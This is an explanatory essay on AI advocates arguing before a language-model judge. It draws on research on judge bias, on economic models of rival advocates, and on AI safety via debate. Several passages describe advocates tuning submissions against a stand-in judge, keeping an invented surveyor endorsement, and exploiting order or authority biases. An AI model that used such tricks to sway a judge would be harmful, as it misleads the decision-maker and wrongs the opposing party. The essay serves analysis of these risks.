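# When both sides of a dispute use AI advocates before an AI judge: does their manipulation cancel out?

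## Two AI advocates before an AI judge, and three possible outcomes

In court and in arbitration, each party argues its case to someone with no stake in the result, who then decides. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now fill all of these roles. One model can write the claimant's submission, another the respondent's, and a third can read both and decide.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe a tension in the judge's role. A judge must be open to persuasion, because a party has not had a hearing if nothing they say could change the judge's mind, but the judge must not decide cases on the skill of the advocates. AI advocates make it more likely that skill will decide the case, because they can redraft a submission all night. But both parties have them, so it is natural to hope that equally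 strong advocacy on each side will leave the verdict unchanged.

### A builder, a client and a language-model judge

Suppose a builder has finished an extension and wants the last $40,000 of the price. The client refuses to pay because the work ran six weeks late and the skylight leaks. They have agreed to have the dispute decided solely on the contract, the emails, some photographs and one written submission from each side. Each side gives the file to its own AI advocate and asks for the most persuasive submission it can write. Each advocate writes a draft, tests it on a language model standing in for the judge, and revises whatever failed to convince, repeating this until the stand-in's view of the case stops changing. Both submissions then go to the real judge, which is also a language model.

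An AI arbitrator already handles two-party construction disputes, and a human arbitrator revises and issues each award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* distinguishes the AI arbitrator from a separate Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision to plan with.

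The language-model judge in Suttle and Lillis's experiments is just an ordinary model with a prompt. The prompt contains the facts, the central legal question and each side's argument, with instructions to reason step by step about how a court of the relevant country should decide and to write only the winning party's name on the last line, which a program then reads. Out of about 24,000 trials, Suttle and Lillis had to discard only 35 for lack of a clear name, though they noticed that the name occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. A model that mediates works the same way but proposes terms instead of naming a winner.

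AI developers have used such judges for years, mostly to grade the output of other models, so their weaknesses are fairly well known. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists the main ones from earlier research. The judges tend to favor the answer that comes first, longer answers, and answers from their own model family, and they judge less well in languages with little training data.

### What optimizing a submission covers

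The builder's advocate might begin by finding an email in which the client asked for a larger skylight, and a clause that extends the deadline whenever the client changes the design. This is a real argument that a fair judge would want to hear. Next, the advocate might move the email to the first paragraph, cut two weak points, and adjust the tone by calling the client's complaint "an afterthought". Finally, it might find that the stand-in judge rules for the builder more often when the submission says an experienced surveyor would agree, although no surveyor has looked at the roof. The loop of drafting and testing keeps both the email and the imaginary surveyor because it selects for whatever raises the success rate.

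Suttle and Lillis usefully divide the honest methods on this list into two kinds. An advocate can do better than its rival by raising a point the rival missed, which gives the judge something new to consider and plausibly improves the decision. Or it can make the same point more convincingly, which makes the judge more likely to agree but adds no information.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish between rational persuasion and manipulation of human targets. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the target free to scrutinize them, while manipulation gets around the target's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) applies much the same distinction to AI targets, counting accurate citation of rules and evidence as plain argument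 and the exploitation of mental shortcuts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation by whether the target is fully aware of the influence, a test that is hard to apply to a language model.

No definition of this kind fits every case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that "bypassing reason" misses some manipulation and also catches innocent cases. People accept testimony without consciously reasoning about it, yet a witness who tells the truth manipulates nobody. Likewise, a judge that trusts a genuine surveyor's report because surveyors are usually right is taking a sensible shortcut. For a dispute, it seems best to separate argument from manipulation by reference to the merits, meaning what the facts and the applicable rules support regardless of how well anyone argues. A passage that gives the judge a fact, a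 rule or a step of reasoning that bears on the merits is informative argument, however the advocate found it. A passage that works by misstating the case file or triggering a bias is manipulation. Emphasis, order and tone fall in between, and most skilled advocacy, whether by humans or AI, consists largely of these.

Words with no bearing on the merits can change a model's judgment. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model write wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked 14 language models to grade them from 0 to 5, with and without an added phrase. One phrase claimed that a mathematics expert had validated the answer, and another that the judge had consistently supported such reasoning before. Grades rose by as much as 8%. On one set of competition problems, the appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average grade from 3.88 to 4.19. An appeal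 to pity mostly failed, and often lowered the grade. Hwang and colleagues found that the phrases also worked when the judge chose between two submissions, which is a different task from grading one solution. But the models they tested are now old, and the effects may not be the same size for a current judge in a contract dispute.

Biases also differ from judge to judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models, including Llama, preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different method to measure length bias in 21 judges and found almost none. An advocate therefore gains little from a general list of biases, but a good deal from practising on the model that will decide the dispute. If both parties can practise on it, they may learn to exploit the same bias, leaving neither with an advantage.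 Biases that only one party can exploit, such as a preference for whichever submission comes second, cannot cancel out this way.

### Cancellation, noise and tilt

Three things can happen to the builder's verdict once both sides have optimized. *Cancellation* means the verdict in this case is the same as if neither side had optimized. *Noise* means verdicts follow the merits less closely, but no identifiable party gains on average. For example, the builder loses a case he should have won because the client's advocate happened on a better draft, and next month another client loses a case she should have won for the same reason. *Tilt* is a systematic advantage for the party with the stronger advocate, as when the builder's firm pays for the newest model and its clients use a free one. Noise and tilt can occur together, but cancellation in every case would rule out both.

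Tilt is the easiest of the three outcomes to detect. If two advocates argue many disputes against each other, and each argues each side equally often, the merits help both equally. Each should then win 50% of the time unless the judge is responding to who argued. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability this way, as the win rate's distance from 50%.

However, a 50% win rate does not establish cancellation, because a judge that tosses a coin would produce the same rate. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge can look unpersuadable because it holds to its own analysis, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and answers more or less at random. Noise does not show up in the win rate either, since by definition its gains and losses even out between the advocates.

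Finding noise requires looking at verdicts case by case. When the experimenter knows the right answers, they can compare the judge's accuracy on plain submissions with its accuracy on optimized ones. When competent lawyers disagree about the answer, accuracy can't be measured, so the experimenter has to use agreement instead, which is the share of cases in which the optimized submissions lead to the same verdict as the plain ones. Agreement is a poorer guide because it falls whenever a verdict changes, even for the better. For example, the verdict should change if the builder's plain submission overlooked the email about the skylight and the optimized one found it, but that change would still lower agreement.

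AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave judges identical text ten times, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversed about 5% of its verdicts, and the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the four judges. Researchers studying advocacy have to measure this rate for their own judge before attributing changed verdicts to the advocates.

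The order of the submissions matters more. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in a set of hard legal cases, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. For almost every judge, this was well above the inconsistency when the same model decided the same cases without arguments. An experimenter should therefore run each pair of submissions in both orders, or at least randomize the order, before drawing conclusions from a changed verdict.

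### A model with numbers

A small model shows how the three outcomes fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the judge finds for the side that deserves to win. The odds of a correct verdict are then *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Suppose that

log-odds of a correct verdict = merits + deserving side's persuasive effort − other side's persuasive effort

Here "effort" means effective push from any source, not hours or money spent. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 1 mean odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

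Economists have long used this form. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) made the chance of winning a contest, including a lawsuit, depend in this way on the difference between the two sides' efforts. The formula has no term for the merits, so equal efforts always give each side a 50% chance. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) let success in a lawsuit depend on true fault as well as effort. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derived a similar formula from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In logarithms, the court's belief in guilt is its initial leaning, plus a term for the truth, plus what the plaintiff's resources produced, minus what the defendant's produced. The court takes the evidence at face value and does not consider what it cost to produce, so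 the bigger spender can mislead it.

Now suppose the builder deserves to win, with merits of 1. If neither side optimizes, the judge gets it right 73% of the time. If both optimize equally well, their efforts cancel in the sum and the figure is still 73%, whether each side's effort is 1 or 10.

Even two copies of the same model are unlikely to make equal efforts in every case, because one may find the email while the other misses the clause that answers it. Suppose the deserving side is ahead by 1 in half of all cases and behind by 1 in the other half. When it is ahead, the log-odds are 2 and the judge is right 88% of the time. When it is behind, they are 0 and the judge is right 50% of the time. The average is 69%. A lead of 1 adds only 15 points to the original 73%, while a deficit of 1 takes away 23, because a judge that is already mostly right has less room to improve than to get worse.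 With a gap of 2, the average falls to 61%.

| Gap between the efforts | Correct when the deserving side is ahead | Correct when it is behind | Average accuracy | Verdicts that change | Stronger advocate's win rate, if always the same one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 73% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 19% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 34% | 84% |

The second-to-last column counts changed verdicts with the judge's own randomness held fixed, so that only the submissions can make a difference. With a gap of 1, optimization changes 15% of verdicts from wrong to right when the deserving side is ahead and 23% from right to wrong when it is behind. On average, 19% of verdicts change, although accuracy drops by only four points. The final column gives an advocate's win rate if it always has the lead and argues for the deserving side half the time. Accuracy is the same as when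 the lead varies at random, but that advocate wins 69% or 84% of its cases instead of 50%. The same loss of accuracy can therefore come from random errors or from a consistent advantage for one advocate, and only the win rate distinguishes the two.

The model treats an advocate's effort only as a push toward one side, which leaves out at least one benefit of advocacy. A good argument also informs the judge, so two thorough advocates might together make the merits count for more in the decision.

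The arithmetic does show that efforts can balance across many cases and still change individual verdicts. Something very similar happens without any advocacy. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

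Outcomes changed more often when the two sides were close. Yorke found that 43% changed where the judge had scored the two answers level, compared with 4% to 6% at the widest margins. The model of the builder's case shows a similar pattern. With merits of 3 instead of 1, a gap of 1 changes only about 5% of verdicts and lowers accuracy from 95% to 93%.

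## Economic models of rival advocates before a judge

Economists have been modelling interested parties who try to sway a decision-maker for about forty years, often using a court as the example. They specify what each party can say, what it costs to say it and how the judge responds. They then solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither party could do better by changing only its own. In some models the two sides' manipulation cancels out, while in others it makes the judge's decisions noisier or tilts them toward one side. The result depends largely on how much the judge knows about the advocates.

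### Evidence that a party can withhold but not forge

Suppose the builder's and the client's advocates can omit documents from their submissions but cannot alter or invent any. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such parties reveals all the relevant information.

Suppose first that a builder has no opponent and holds a surveyor's report grading his work from 1 to 10, which the judge knows exists. If he withholds it, a suspicious judge assumes his grade is the average among builders who withhold theirs. Any builder with a better grade will therefore show his report, which lowers the average among the rest, so the next-best builders show theirs too. This continues until every builder with a grade above 1 shows his report, and the judge can infer that anyone who withholds his has a 1. A judge who understands the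 parties' motives and knows what evidence they should have can therefore learn everything from one side, and Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may then be unnecessary.

A judge who takes documents at face value and has no idea what is missing needs each side's opponent to produce what that side leaves out. The builder and the client are fighting over a fixed sum, so the client wants to produce any document the builder wants to hide. If both hold the same file, they will between them produce everything in it, and the judge only has to read it. Milgrom and Roberts find that when interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and suspicion. In general, however, competition is not enough for an unsophisticated judge. The builder and the client might both want to hide a cash payment from the tax office, for instance, and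 then neither would mention it. The client also can't produce a document that only the builder has.

Under these assumptions, stronger advocates on both sides bring the verdict closer to the merits, because an AI that reads every page of the file is less likely to miss the email about the skylight.

The assumption that nobody can forge evidence matters a great deal here. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* drops it. In his model, a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. For example, a builder who inspected the roof already has dated photographs, while one who did not would have to stage them. Evidence that someone could fake is still useful as long as faking it costs more than producing it honestly. Sanchirico studies how to deter bad behavior, and accurate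 verdicts have no direct role in his argument, but the point about cost applies to them too. If an AI can write a convincing inspection record in seconds, honest and dishonest builders can produce one at nearly the same cost, and the judge can no longer tell from the record which kind of builder submitted it.

### Exaggeration that the judge can subtract

Emphasis and framing are different, because a party can exaggerate with them without forging anything. Economists describe this with signal-jamming models, such as Jeremy Stein's well-known 1989 model in which company managers inflate current earnings to impress the stock market. Investors expect the inflation and subtract it, so they aren't fooled. Managers inflate anyway, because investors would still subtract the expected amount from the earnings of a manager who stopped, and he would look worse than he is.

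The same logic works in a dispute. Let the judge award any sum, and let the two submissions together create the impression that the client owes

*s* = *θ* + *a* − *b*

where *θ* is the sum the merits support, *a* is the builder's exaggeration and *b* the client's. Exaggerating gets harder as it grows, so say that the builder's cost is *a*²/8,000 dollars. Each extra dollar of exaggeration adds a dollar to the impression, and he continues until the next one would cost a dollar to produce, which happens at *a* = $4,000. By then he has spent $2,000. The client faces the same costs and does the same.

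A judge who knows all this subtracts $4,000 for the builder, adds $4,000 for the client and awards exactly *θ*. The parties have spent $4,000 between them without changing the award, but neither would gain by stopping alone. If the builder sent an honest submission, he would save $2,000, but the judge would still subtract $4,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a pattern that researchers have also looked for in field data on lawyers.

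A naive judge would also reach the right award here, because the two exaggerations happen to be equal. If the client instead has a better advocate, with costs of *b*²/16,000, the client exaggerates by $8,000 and the naive judge awards $4,000 too little. A judge who knows about the better advocate makes a larger correction and still awards *θ*. The exaggerations can therefore cancel out either because the advocates are equal or because the judge knows how they differ.

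Manipulation need not destroy information, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) note in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. If stronger claims are always cheaper for people with stronger cases, an observer can infer the case from the claim. But people still spend money on their claims. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik calculate what share of the gains this spending uses up when the observer does learn the truth. When the relevant elasticities are constant, the share is *B*/(*B* + *S*), where *B* is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived quality rises by 1%, and *S* measures how fast the cost advantage of better candidates grows with quality. If both equal 1, half of the gains are lost.

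### When the judge does not know how much each side exaggerates

A judge can correct for manipulation only to the extent that it knows how much there is. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in the quality an observer cares about and in their skill at gaming the signal. The observer sees neither directly, so a strong signal may come from a strong case or from a skilled gamer. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the signal reveals more about gaming skill and less about quality.

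The builder's dispute can show the size of the loss. Measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and choose units in which the merits *θ* have a variance of 1. If the judge knows *a* and *b*, it recovers *θ* exactly. Suppose instead that the judge knows only their averages, and that each varies independently from case to case with a variance of 0.5. After the judge corrects for the averages, the impression *s* has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, half of which comes from the merits. The best estimate is then halfway between what the judge expected beforehand and what the submissions suggest, and half of the original uncertainty remains.

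A judge who takes the submissions at face value gives them full weight, so its error is *a* − *b*. Even if the two sides exaggerate equally on average, their unpredictable exaggeration adds noise with a variance of 1, which makes the judge no more accurate than if it ignored both submissions and always awarded the average sum. If clients' advocates exaggerate by one unit more than builders' on average and the judge doesn't correct for it, the mean squared error rises to 2 and every builder can expect to lose from the tilt.

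Variation in the gap between the two sides' exaggerations therefore harms the judge, while stronger AI advocates alone do not if the judge knows how strong they are. If both parties use the same model, their exaggerations may rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the gap drops from 1 to 0.2, the judge should give the submissions a weight of 0.83, and only 17% of the uncertainty remains. If some parties have practised on the judge and others have not, the gap varies more and the judge learns less.

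How much advocates exaggerate also depends on how much weight the judge gives their submissions. In Frankel and Kartik's work on manipulable data, a person inflates data in proportion to their gaming skill times the weight the decision-maker gives it. Their model has a single agent, but the formula also applies to the gap between two advocates. Suppose the variance of 1 arose when the judge gave the submissions full weight. If the judge cuts the weight to 0.5, the advocates exaggerate half as much, and the variance of the gap falls to 0.25. The best weight is then 0.8, but raising the weight to 0.8 makes the advocates exaggerate more. The process settles at a weight of 0.68, with 32% of the uncertainty left.

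Frankel and Kartik prove that a decision-maker who can commit in advance should give the data less weight than this. In the example, the best weight is 0.59, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.29. The commitment is hard to keep because the lower weight reduces exaggeration, so once the submissions arrive, the judge would do better to give them a weight of 0.74.

If a new AI model makes exaggeration twice as easy for both sides, the weight settles at 0.5 and the share of uncertainty that remains rises from 32% to 50%. Neither side gains on average, because the judge corrects for each side's average exaggeration, but awards follow the merits less closely.

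Commitment also matters in Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*. Two senders each know the quality of their own product, and a buyer chooses one or neither. If the buyer picks whichever product looks best, the sellers may have a reason to mislead. If the buyer instead commits beforehand to a suitable rule, possibly a randomized one, the buyer can always make honest reporting an equilibrium and still get the highest possible payoff. The setting is more like two applicants competing for a job than two parties arguing over the same contract, because each sender knows something different.

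### Contests for the verdict

In the models so far, the judge tries to work out the truth. Contest models describe only how effort changes the odds. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard version in 1980 for people competing over a prize, each with a chance of winning proportional to what they put in. Hirshleifer and Osborne added the merits. In the simplest form, as Osório and Luppi (2019) set it out in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, the builder's chance of winning is

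*P* = *mx* / (*mx* + (1 − *m*)*y*)

where *x* is the builder's effort, *y* is the client's, and *m* is the builder's merit share, his chance of winning when both make the same effort. Only the ratio of the efforts matters.

A small increase in effort raises the builder's chance of winning by *P*(1 − *P*)/*x* per unit. If the prize is worth *V* and a unit of effort costs *c*, he adds effort until *V* × *P*(1 − *P*)/*x* = *c*, so his total spending *cx* equals *V* × *P*(1 − *P*). The same expression gives the client's spending, so both sides spend the same amount, whoever has the better case. If their unit costs are equal, they also make equal efforts, and *P* = *m*.

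Suppose the builder now has the weaker case, with a merit share of 0.3, in the dispute over the $40,000. Effort is the number of drafts tested on a stand-in judge.

| Cost per draft, builder / client | Drafts, builder / client | Spending per side | Builder's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 / $100 | 84 / 84 | $8,400 | 30% |
| $50 / $50 | 168 / 168 | $8,400 | 30% |
| $33 / $100 | 295 / 98 | $9,844 | 56% |

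Halving the price of a draft for both sides doubles the number of drafts but leaves the odds and the total bill unchanged, because each party spends its savings on keeping up with the other. If they could agree to submit one plain draft each, the builder's chance of winning would still be 30%, and together they would save almost all of the $16,800.

When only the builder's costs fall, to a third of the client's, he becomes the favorite despite having the weaker case. This is tilt, and it happens even though the client responds as well as possible and spends more than before.

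Hirshleifer and Osborne define a just outcome as one where the plaintiff's success equals the defendant's degree of fault. The first two rows meet that standard on average. In their analysis, whether a legal system meets it depends on how decisive effort is relative to true fault. Raising both sides' efforts to a power below 1 makes effort less decisive. With a power of one half, the builder with the cheap drafts wins 43% of the time instead of 56%.

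The reassuring result about equal cost cuts assumes that the judge responds to the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If the judge responds to the difference instead, as in Hirshleifer's 1989 formula, doubling both efforts also doubles the gap between them, so a slight initial advantage grows as both sides increase their efforts. Nobody can tell from the theory which formula describes a given language model.

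The standard formula also puts no ceiling on what effort can achieve. If the same builder paid a hundredth of what the client pays for each draft, it would win 98% of the time. Osório and Luppi find this implausible for litigation and propose another formula, in which each side's arguments have a fixed strength between 0.5 and 1, and the opponent can exploit whatever part is unsound. If the builder's strength is 0.6 and the client's is 0.9, equal efforts give the builder a 35% chance. Three times the client's effort raises this to about 48%, but no amount of effort takes it past 60%. Whether a court or a model has such a ceiling is an empirical question. There may be none for an advocate that exploits a bias in the judge, because it doesn't rely on a limited supply of sound arguments.

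The parties' effort also depends on who pays the legal costs. Osório and Luppi find that, in cases that reach trial, the parties always put in more effort when the loser pays both sides' costs than when each pays its own. Cheap AI drafting does not remove this incentive, since the parties may still have to pay human experts and lawyers.

Skaperdas and Vaidya also find that the effect of effort depends on how well the parties know the judge. Suppose the judge finds for the claimant whenever the probability that the claim is right passes some threshold. If the parties are unsure of the judge's initial leaning, extra effort by one side raises its chances gradually, as in the table. If they know the leaning and the threshold, the side whose evidence is stronger after adjusting for these is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest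 bidder takes the prize. In equilibrium the parties randomize their effort, because a rival could slightly outbid any predictable amount.

In the all-pay version, with a judge who has no initial leaning and decides on the balance of probabilities, the same builder has a 21% chance of winning when both sides' drafts cost the same, and a 61% chance when his cost a third as much as his opponent's. The corresponding figures in the table were 30% and 56%. With a more predictable judge, the merits matter more when the advocates are equal, but an advantage in advocacy also matters more.

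All-or-nothing verdicts may also encourage advocates to take risks. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies contests between identical players who choose how risky their performance will be. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make performance better on average but also riskier. By this reasoning, an advocate has more reason to try a draft that could do very well or very badly when the judge must name one winner than when the judge can split the sum.

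### An expert against a quack, and opponents with unequal budgets

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who has to choose between an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing about it. The answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Both speakers state a number at the same time, and each wants only to be chosen. The judge has a rough estimate of the answer, which is off by at most a known margin, so it can rule out any speaker whose number is further than that from its estimate.

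In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth. The quack picks numbers with the same frequencies as true answers would have, so his statements look right in the aggregate but have no connection to the case. When both numbers are compatible with what the judge knows, the judge favors the more extreme one. This removes the advantage of bluffing with moderate answers, which are the least likely to conflict with what the judge knows. If the judge chose at random instead, the quack would give moderate answers more often, and the expert would be tempted to depart slightly from the truth.

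The judge's own knowledge limits how well this can work. Under these assumptions, a judge whose reading may be off by up to 0.5 picks the quack 21% of the time. The rate falls to 5% if the reading may be off by up to 0.1, and rises to 33% if it may be off by up to 1. Hörner and Onuchic show that neither a more elaborate form of debate nor a commitment by the judge would improve on the truthful equilibrium. Their main application is a human evaluator comparing two chatbots' answers. The model fits a contract dispute less well, because each advocate in such a dispute has a fixed side to defend and both usually know a good deal about the case.

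*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two opposing senders with unequal resources. Both watch something that switches between state 0 and state 1. One wants the receiver to believe it is in state 1, the other in state 0. They can report only the truth, but they choose how often to report each state, within a budget. The receiver believes the latest report, or ignores all reports and assumes state 0 if that works better. The sender who prefers state 1 must therefore report state 0 often enough to be worth listening to.

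A small amount of opposition helps that sender, because the opponent's reports of state 0 supply credibility that the sender would otherwise have to use its own budget to build. The model's formulas give the following numbers when the two states are equally common, each lasts one unit of time on average, and a correct belief is worth 0.6 in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1. If a sender has a budget of 2 and its opponent is silent, the receiver holds the sender's preferred belief 68% of the time. This rises to 71% if the opponent enters with a budget of 0.5, but falls to 60% if the opponent has a budget of 1. The opponent does better to stay silent unless its budget is at least about 0.61. The receiver also gains when a well-funded opponent enters. Its average payoff rises from 0.30, the value of ignoring everyone, to 0.34, though perfect knowledge would be worth 0.50. One sender with the combined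 budget would leave the receiver at 0.30.

The analogy is loose, because legal submissions are not a stream of status reports. But it suggests that having two sides helps a decision-maker only if the weaker side has the means to mount a serious challenge. Without those means, the weaker side may prefer to say nothing.

### Why keep advocates at all

Advocacy can waste money and obscure the merits of a case, so one alternative is for the judge to investigate alone. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996) compares the two methods, assuming that the parties report selectively in their own interest and that an investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Even under these assumptions, the adversarial procedure is strictly better.

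A simple case shows one source of the advantage. The truth is equally likely to favor the builder or the client, and a decisive document, which nobody can forge, proves which. A judge who searches alone, finds the document half the time and guesses otherwise is right in 75% of cases. Suppose the parties search instead. The builder knows the site and would find the document 80% of the time, and the client only 20%, which averages to the same 50%. The judge rules against the builder unless he proves his case. When the truth favors the client, the builder can prove nothing, so the judge is always right. When it favors the builder, the judge is right 80% of the time, which makes overall accuracy 90%.

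The gain comes from the builder's silence, which is informative because he had every reason to speak. An arbitrator learns much less from its own failure to find anything. The 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* adds that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true for an investigating arbitrator. This is encouraging for AI advocates, since they are good at searching a file thoroughly. But the judge has to know which party was in a position to find the evidence, and should put the burden of proof on that party.

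Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, make a different argument, about motivation. A single investigator whose reward depends on the decision gains little by finding evidence for both the builder and the client, because the two may offset each other and leave the decision unchanged. Two advocates, each paid to advance one cause, will both search hard. The argument is somewhat weaker when the searcher is a language model, because the court can run one search for each side without offering a share of the winnings, though the parties would still know things that are not in the file.

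But advocates present evidence selectively. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat a court as a statistician. Under the adversarial system, the court compares the most favorable piece of evidence from each side. Under an idealized inquisitorial system, it averages all the evidence. They find that neither method is always better.

Suppose each side draws ten independent pieces of evidence that scatter around the truth in a bell curve with a variance of 1. The builder shows the highest of his ten, the client shows the lowest of the other ten, and the judge takes the midpoint. The midpoint is right on average, but its error variance is about 0.17, against 0.05 for the average of all twenty pieces. If the evidence is instead spread evenly between two limits, the extremes fall close to those limits and the midpoint is slightly more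 accurate than the average. In either case, the midpoint is right on average only if both sides draw the same number of pieces. If the builder draws a hundred pieces to the client's ten, his highest is more extreme on average, and under the bell curve this moves the midpoint in his favor by almost half a standard deviation. An AI that generates many candidate arguments and submits the best one has the same kind of advantage over a rival that generates few, unless the judge knows how many each side generated.

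Money can buy those extra draws. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial method always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial method may still be preferable because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial method, that spending depends mainly on what each person can afford, which can create large inequalities.

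### Where a language-model judge departs from the models

The economic models in which the verdict survives manipulation assume that the judge knows roughly how much each advocate exaggerates, what evidence each party could have produced, and what to infer from a party's silence. An AI judge that receives two finished submissions sees none of this directly. The text does not show whether a submission is a first draft or the best of 300, or which AI wrote it. The court could tell the judge to expect exaggeration, but a general warning would at best convey the average amount, and the losses in the muddled-information example came from variation around the average.

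There is also some evidence that language models take claims at face value. Hwang and colleagues' judges, for example, gave credit for an invented expert endorsement. A strategic reader would give such an unsupported claim no weight, since anyone can make it. The judges behaved more like the trusting court in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model. The two economists defend their assumption with psychological research on human audiences, so the weakness is not unique to machines.

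Parties can get to know a language-model judge unusually well because, unlike with a human arbitrator, they can test their case a hundred times in advance on a copy of the judge or a similar model. This moves the dispute toward the all-pay version of the contest, where small advantages are decisive. The judge's inconsistency has the opposite effect. If identical text can produce different verdicts, and the court randomizes the order of the submissions, the parties cannot be sure where the threshold lies.

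The order in which a judge reads the two sides can also bias its verdict. Contest models can represent this bias as a multiplier on one side's evidence, in which case equal efforts no longer give the outcome the merits support. Many verdicts changed with the order in Suttle and Lillis's hard cases, so the multiplier may be large for some judges. Extra drafting by both sides doesn't remove the bias if the ratio of their efforts stays the same.

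A language model can commit to a way of deciding and keep to it after seeing the submissions, because its developers fix its parameters before the dispute begins. In this respect it is closer than a human to the judge in the theory. A court could use this to apply Frankel and Kartik's advice, for instance by having the model form a view from the contract and the emails first, and then limiting how far the submissions can change that view. But Frankel and Kartik assume that manipulation contributes nothing useful. If a submission contains the email that decides the case, a judge that discounts submissions will also give that email too little weight.

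## Why debate theory expects truth to win, and what that requires

In the economic models, the judge has to know roughly how much each side exaggerates. AI safety researchers have studied an arrangement in which the judge can know very little, because each advocate exposes the other's false statements. If this works, strong advocacy on both sides does more than cancel out, because it brings the verdict closer to the truth than the judge could get alone.

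*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, two AIs receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each AI has a reason to look for flaws in what the other says. Both can be copies of the same model, so neither should be able to tell lies that are too clever for the other to catch.

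The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar loses to an honest opponent, and training should push both AIs toward the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. They compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score at the end. If two equally strong players continue from that move, the result gives the beginner some evidence of whether it was good.

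### Narrowing an argument to one step

Suppose the builder's advocate claims that 1,024 delivery receipts add up to $60,000, when they add up to $52,000, and the judge has time to read only one receipt. The builder's advocate must give a figure for each half of the pile. The two figures must add up to $60,000, so the advocate can choose where to put the extra $8,000, but at least one figure will be too high. The client's advocate, who has added up the receipts, points to a half with an inflated figure, and the builder's advocate then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one receipt remains, and the builder's advocate has claimed too much for it. The judge reads it and finds for the client, having checked ten sums and one receipt.

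Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, to show which questions debate can settle. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser proposing solutions, this judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found. With two opposing advisers and enough rounds, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For example, the two sides can settle how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number by repeatedly halving the range, as they did with the pile of receipts, until the judge has to check only one number.

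The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical models to settle every question in PSPACE. They still find the result encouraging because it shows that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what the AIs can be trained to do.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

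The client's advocate found the inflated half of the pile because it could add up the receipts. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. The problem had come up in experiments with human debaters, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

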